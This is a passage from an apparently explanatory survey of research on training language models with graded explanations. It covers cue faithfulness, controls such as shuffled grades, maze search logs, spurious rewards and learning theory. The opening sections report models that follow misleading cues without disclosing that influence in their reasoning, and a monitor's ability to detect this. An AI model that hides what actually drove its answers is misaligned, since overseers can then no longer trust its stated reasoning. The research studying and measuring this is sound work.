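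On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor could identify rose from 12% to 87%. The monitor wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The training also worked for cues the model had not seen before, and usually reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Rewriting reached a given level of faithfulness about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone and, unlike reinforcement learning, did not make the reasoning longer.

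The training worked much less well for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts measured this with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the monitor flags and the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag. This score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. When the researchers changed the question itself instead of a cue, predictions improved by about two points at most. The model seems to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to give a full account of its reasoning.

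In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuning taught models to predict what would influence their decisions, raising the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to more than 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions, they still struggled to mention the influences they had correctly identified.

Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning still mentions a cue's influence after later training rewards following the cue. They fine-tuned a model on reasoning that mentioned the influence of two cues, then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers that followed these and five other cues. The model learned to follow the five new cues almost every time, but only 6% of its responses did so without mentioning the influence, compared with 88% for a model without the initial fine-tuning. Partway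 through reinforcement learning, whether a response mentioned an influence was a fairly good indicator of whether the cue had influenced the answer. By the end, almost every response mentioned an influence, which was accurate only because the model was also following the cue almost every time.

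## Testing whether the model generalises better

A model that admits to following a misleading cue is more honest, but it still gets the question wrong. Whether training on explanations improves answers to unfamiliar questions is a separate matter, and "generalises better" can mean several things. For a model trained to simplify fractions, it could refer to any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
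|---|---|
| Higher scores on similar problems | More right answers on new fractions from the same source |
| Sounder reasoning on similar problems | Fewer right answers that depend on cancelling digits |
| Transfer to other domains | More right answers in logic, without any training in logic |
| Resistance to misleading cues | More right answers on fractions such as 26/64, where cancelling digits fails |

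Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if cancelling digits gives the right answer for every fraction from that source, a model could raise its score on similar problems by cancelling more often.

Explanations can also generalise from one model to another, which is a different property. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five models one another's private reasoning on 100 medical calculations, after removing any stated answers. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, but the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model with an outcome reward. Agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a Llama model, agreement and accuracy rose. Reasoning that increases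 agreement between models may therefore not make their answers more accurate.

### A fair test

A fair test trains several copies of one model on the same problems and varies only the reward. One copy gets only an outcome reward, while another gets both an outcome reward and an explanation grade. Because running the grader uses extra computation, the first copy should get enough additional training to make the total computation equal.

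A third copy gets the outcome reward and shuffled explanation grades, so that each response receives a grade meant for another. Any gain that remains after shuffling can't come from the grader's assessment of the reasoning. Shuffling the grades of right and wrong answers separately is best, because the shuffled grades will still be higher for right answers if the real ones were, and will lose only their information about the reasoning. With two right answers in a group, a random shuffle leaves both grades in place half the time, so developers may need larger groups.

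Developers should then test the trained copies on problems like those in training, problems where the shortcut fails, and problems from another domain. People or a model unrelated to the training grader should judge the reasoning without knowing which copy wrote it. Developers should also repeat the training several times and decide in advance which saved version to test, because training on explanation grades can go well for hundreds of updates and then collapse.

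Here are some hypothetical results for the fractions model:

| Training reward | Right answers, similar fractions | Sound reasoning among those right answers | Right answers where cancelling fails | Right answers in logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 80% | 60% | 45% | 34% |
| Answers and shuffled grades | 82% | 62% | 52% | 35% |
| Answers and real grades | 84% | 80% | 66% | 36% |

If each test has 400 problems, differences of up to about 7 points could come from the choice of problems alone, so the small gains on similar fractions and in logic are not convincing. On problems where cancelling fails, the model with real grades did 21 points better than the one trained only on answers. Shuffled grades account for 7 of those points, which leaves 14 for the content of the grades. Without the shuffled arm, researchers would have credited the grader with all 21. The score for sound reasoning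 also rose by 20 points, and shuffled grades account for only 2 of them.

These results would support the claims about sounder reasoning and misleading cues, but not the other two. Using a judge unrelated to the training grader matters most for the figures on sound reasoning. If the model had learned to write unsound solutions that the training grader scored highly, the same grader would also score them highly in the test.

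### What earlier studies compared

The table lists the main training experiments and a useful control missing from each one's main comparison:

| Study | Claim it tested | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Similar problems, sounder reasoning | Shuffled step labels |
| Lightman and colleagues | Choosing among answers, including in other subjects | Any training of the solver |
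| *Math-Shepherd* | Similar problems | A reward from a program that checks answers |
| *StepWiser* | Similar problems | Shuffled step labels |
| Mang and colleagues | Similar problems, sounder reasoning | Gemini's scores without a checklist |
| Pappone and colleagues | Similar problems, better explanations | Shuffled tutors' explanations |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Sounder reasons, other domains | Shuffled annotators' points |
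| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Sounder proofs | A comparable model trained without the grader |
| *QED-Nano* | Similar problems, transfer from proofs to final answers | An answer-only arm |
| *PAPO* | Similar problems | Shuffled grades |
| *Stop Summation* | Similar problems | Shuffled step scores |
| *VeriGate* | Similar problems | Shuffled step scores |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | Similar problems, sounder reasoning | Shuffled checklist points |
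| Palandye and colleagues | Similar problems, sounder reasoning | Repeated training runs |
| Yu and colleagues | Similar problems, answers that depend on the reasoning | A test of whether the reasoning was valid |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Misleading cues | A shortcut unknown to the developers |
| Ludan and colleagues | Misleading cues | Explanation grades, since the models only imitated text |
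| Ross, Peters and Marasović | Misleading cues | Explanation grades, for the same reason |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Transfer to other situations | The same responses without the ethical reasoning |
| Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez | Misleading cues | Random marks |
| Tao and Shokri | Misleading cues | Randomly placed highlights |
| Stacey and colleagues | Similar problems, misleading cues, other kinds of text | None (shuffled targets included) |
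| Shrestha and colleagues | Misleading cues | None (random marks included) |
| Ying and colleagues | Similar problems, misleading cues | None (random marks included) |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | Misleading cues | None (random words included) |

Most of the reinforcement learning studies tested whether models scored higher on similar problems, which is the claim least related to the reasons for grading explanations. The best-controlled studies looked at attributions and found that random hints or random words sometimes helped as much as those provided by humans. An experiment with mazes suggests that written explanations sometimes have the same problem.

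### Reasoning copied from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and started with random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge of language or mazes.

Some of the models learned to write a search log before the path. The logs came from A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

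f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The log records each square that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring. A program can replay a log and check every entry, so the researchers did not need a judge model to decide whether the reasoning was valid.

They compared models that learned to write only the path, a correct log followed by the path, or a log from an unrelated maze followed by the correct path. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes, either mazes without loops or grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often the models found a legal path:

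| Training mazes | Text before the path | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct log | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Log from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct log | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Log from another maze | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

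Learning to write a log helped a great deal, even when the training logs were about the wrong maze. Models trained on these unrelated logs often did better than models trained on correct ones, although none of the logs they wrote was valid. Repeating the random-wall experiment from different starting weights gave a similar result. Models trained on unrelated logs scored 87.8% on cave-like mazes, compared with 66.3% for those trained on correct logs.

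One possible reason is that a correct log has to match the maze, which may be hard to keep up on an unfamiliar one, whereas models trained on unrelated logs only had to write something that looked like a log. Between 31% and 36% of the logs written by models trained on correct logs were malformed, compared with 4% to 10% for models trained on unrelated logs. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced only some of the correct logs with unrelated ones. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of unrelated logs approached 100%. They conclude that the consistency of the training text mattered more than its correctness.

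Even models trained on correct logs did not reliably use the algorithm. The researchers trained one on mazes whose logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on new mazes in that range and on harder ones. In the training range, it found 67.8% of the paths, and 87.9% of those came with a valid log. For mazes needing logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2% of the paths, and only 51.8% of those came with a valid log.

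Further training with an outcome reward raised accuracy without making the logs more reliable. For the model trained on random walls and correct logs, accuracy on the same kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right answers with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on unrelated logs reached 98.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid logs. But on mazes without loops, the share of valid logs stayed close to 98% for the model trained on correct logs.

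The results were different for a model that already knew language. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the logs written out in English:

| Text before the path | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct log | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Log from another maze | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

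Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, because Qwen3-8B was still far better after training on unrelated logs than before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone also made it far better, and accuracy with unrelated logs was slightly or much lower than with paths alone on all three kinds of maze. Correct logs raised accuracy by 21 points on mazes with long corridors but lowered it on cave-like ones. The lower accuracy with unrelated logs fits the finding by Ross, Peters and Marasović that shuffled explanations made pretrained models less accurate.

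The content of an explanation therefore probably matters for pretrained models. The experiments on untrained models are still a good reason to include a shuffled arm, because they show that a large gain from training on reasoning can depend little on the reasoning's content. None of these models were graded on their explanations, so the experiments do not show what happens when training rewards valid logs.

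*Position* (2025), by the same research group, argues that people should not treat the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. This argument applies to private reasoning rather than explanations written afterwards, so it doesn't undermine grading a model's shown working so that a reader can check it.

### Rewards assigned at random

Reinforcement learning needs a further control, because some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. Accuracy then rose as follows:

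| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Responses chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards rarely helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with most of the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only when training rewarded right answers. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewarding right answers clearly worked best, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed that model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

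Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote a Python program and predicted the output without running it. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with Python to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, to 64.4%, without any training.

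They also withheld the reward from any solution that used Python. The reward for putting an answer in a box then stopped helping, as expected under this account. But the reward for wrong answers still helped, so Python can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have learned to repeat itself less, for example.

Good and bad solutions are equally likely to receive a random reward, so it is harder to see how such rewards could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is *clipping*, which limits how much one round of training can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore favour text that the model already tends to write. When the team removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

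Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to provide a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's responses less varied, but that this alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains may not be limited to Qwen's mathematics models.

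Some of the gains may come from memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

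The training prompts may also contribute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards carried no information about correctness in either case, but the instruction could still bring out useful behaviour for training to reinforce.

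These findings matter for explanation grades because many of the experiments start from Qwen models. *Stop Summation*, for example, trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and some of the improvement it reports might have happened with random rewards. Comparing two rewards on the same model removes only the effects they share. An explanation grader that happens to give higher scores to solutions with Python could beat an outcome reward by strengthening the model's habit of using Python, even if it can't tell good reasoning from bad.

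An arm with random rewards would measure how much a model improves with no feedback about correctness. The arm with shuffled grades, by contrast, keeps the real outcome reward and removes only the information about explanations. Testing a second model family and using problems newer than the models would also help. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that, even with random rewards, Qwen models can show large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

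### A reward for stable reasoning

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues designed a reward meant to improve generalisation directly. They first checked what existing rewards measure, using the same human-judged solutions they used to compare lucky guesses and near-misses. Scores from two existing step graders followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps.

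Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of training step graders, which uses examples sorted by whether the final answer is right. That can't be the full explanation, because one of the two graders was trained on PRM800K, in which people labelled the steps.

Their own reward, which they call *causal counterfactual*, tests whether small disturbances to a step would change the answer. The model divides its solution into marked steps. At the end of each one, a program takes the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, u, and adds a little random noise to get u′. It then compares the probabilities of the possible answers before and after, q and q′. The reward for the step is

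average of exp(−‖q − q′‖²/τ) + λ × average of ‖u′‖²/‖u‖²

where the averages run over several samples of noise, τ controls how harshly the reward treats changes, and λ is 0.9. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If noise changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the squared distance is 0.02 and the first term is 0.82. If noise changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the first term drops to 0.04.

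The second term is meant to stop the model from earning rewards for empty steps that nothing can disturb, but it can't separate informative steps from empty ones. The size of the noise is proportional to the size of u, so by the paper's definition the expected value of the ratio is 1 + α² for every step, where α is the chosen noise level. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that both terms improved results.

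A model can also give a stable answer without reasoning well. If it has memorised that 16/64 is 1/4, it might give that answer whatever the noise and earn a high reward. Changing the question to 26/64 would expose a model that cancels the 6s, but adding noise to its internal state may not. The paper proves that its reward favours reasoning that generalises, but the proof assumes that the noise covers the irrelevant features of a problem, which is hard to check for a real model.

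Wang and colleagues added the new reward to an outcome reward and trained three models. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Best earlier method | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.3% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.3% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
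| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 68.6% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

The new reward beat the outcome reward by 2.2 to 3.5 points, a solid gain on similar problems, and took about 20% more computing time. Wang and colleagues also report success on programming, common sense and formal logic, which are more direct tests of transfer. But all three models in the table derive from Qwen, and the comparison did not include random or shuffled rewards, so it is unclear whether the models improved because the reward identified reasoning that generalises.

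### When answers alone are enough, in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions grading explanations has only a limited advantage over grading answers, even though it provides more information. They consider a fixed collection of n solutions, each with H steps. A learner given step feedback receives a reward for every step, while one given outcome feedback receives only the total.

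Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. A single total could fit many combinations, but different solutions share steps, so enough totals can narrow them down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting how well a new model will do is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the collection covers the new model's behaviour. If the new model takes some step in some situation twice as often as the collection does, and nothing is further out of proportion, C is 2. By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many.

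C depends on individual steps rather than whole solutions. Suppose each solution involves ten choices between two options, and both options at each step lead to the same next situation. If the choices in the collection were made at random and the new model always takes the first option, C is 2. But only 1 in 1,024 of the collection's solutions has the first option all ten times, so comparing whole solutions gives a ratio of 1,024. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback could depend on this much larger ratio.

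This is less reassuring for language models. When a model writes token by token, its situation includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ early never reach the same situation later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case C grows to the ratio for whole solutions. Their result is more useful when different routes lead to the same situation, as they often do for a robot moving around a room.

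The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. This assumption fails if cancelling the 6s deserves no reward as a step but leads to an answer that earns full marks. The theorem therefore applies to learning to get high outcome rewards and does not guarantee sound reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also analyse step labels that come from continuing a solution. They prove that rewarding a step's progress, meaning the change in the expected result, is safe because maximising total progress also maximises the final result. Rewarding the expected result after each step is not always safe. For example, a harmless padding sentence that leaves the chance of success at 87.5% makes no progress, but a reward that added up the chances of success would give it another 0.875.

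### How much seeing the reasoning can help

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ask how many fewer examples a learner needs if each one includes the reasoning. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which produced all the examples. It discards every rule that disagrees with an example and picks any that remains. To be at least 1 − δ sure of a rule that gives wrong answers no more than a fraction ε of the time, it is enough to have

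(log N + log(1/δ)) / ε examples with answers alone, or (log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε) examples with reasoning,

where N is the number of rules. To find I(ε), take every rule whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. For each, find the share of problems on which both its reasoning and its answer match the true rule's. I(ε) is −log of the largest such share.

Suppose there are 1,000 rules, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With answers alone, about 990 examples are enough. If none of the bad rules matches the true rule's reasoning and answer on more than 37% of problems, I(ε) is about 1 and 10 examples are enough. A bad rule might give the right answer 98% of the time, but checking its reasoning as well would rule it out after far fewer examples.

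The benefit depends on the reasoning. If the reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, I(ε) is no higher than what the answers alone provide. If each piece of reasoning reveals the entire rule, a single example is enough to learn it. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of examples needed, so I(ε) is not just a product of their method. Their simulations with simple machines that read strings of symbols closely matched the predictions.

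Under these assumptions, seeing the reasoning never hurts, but it can hurt if no candidate rule can reproduce the reasoning in the examples. A learner that tries to match both reasoning and answers may then rate every rule as equally bad, even if one gets all the answers right. Something similar could happen when a small model imitates explanations that are too difficult for it.

The theory covers models that learn by imitating reasoning, not by being graded on it. A grade contains less information than a worked solution, since a score from 0 to 10 can take only 11 values, so the savings from grading would probably be smaller. The theory also doesn't account for how easily a network can find the right rule. A log from an unrelated maze contains no information about the right path, yet learning to write such logs raised accuracy from 10% to 83% in the maze models that started untrained.

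The main theorems also assume that test problems come from the same source as the training problems. Suppose that source contains only fractions on which cancelling digits works, such as 16/64. Answers alone could then never distinguish cancelling from dividing, but a single worked solution would. Cancelling never gives a wrong answer on these fractions, so it does not count as a bad rule under the theory. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a model shown the division will divide on 26/64, where cancelling gives the wrong answer.
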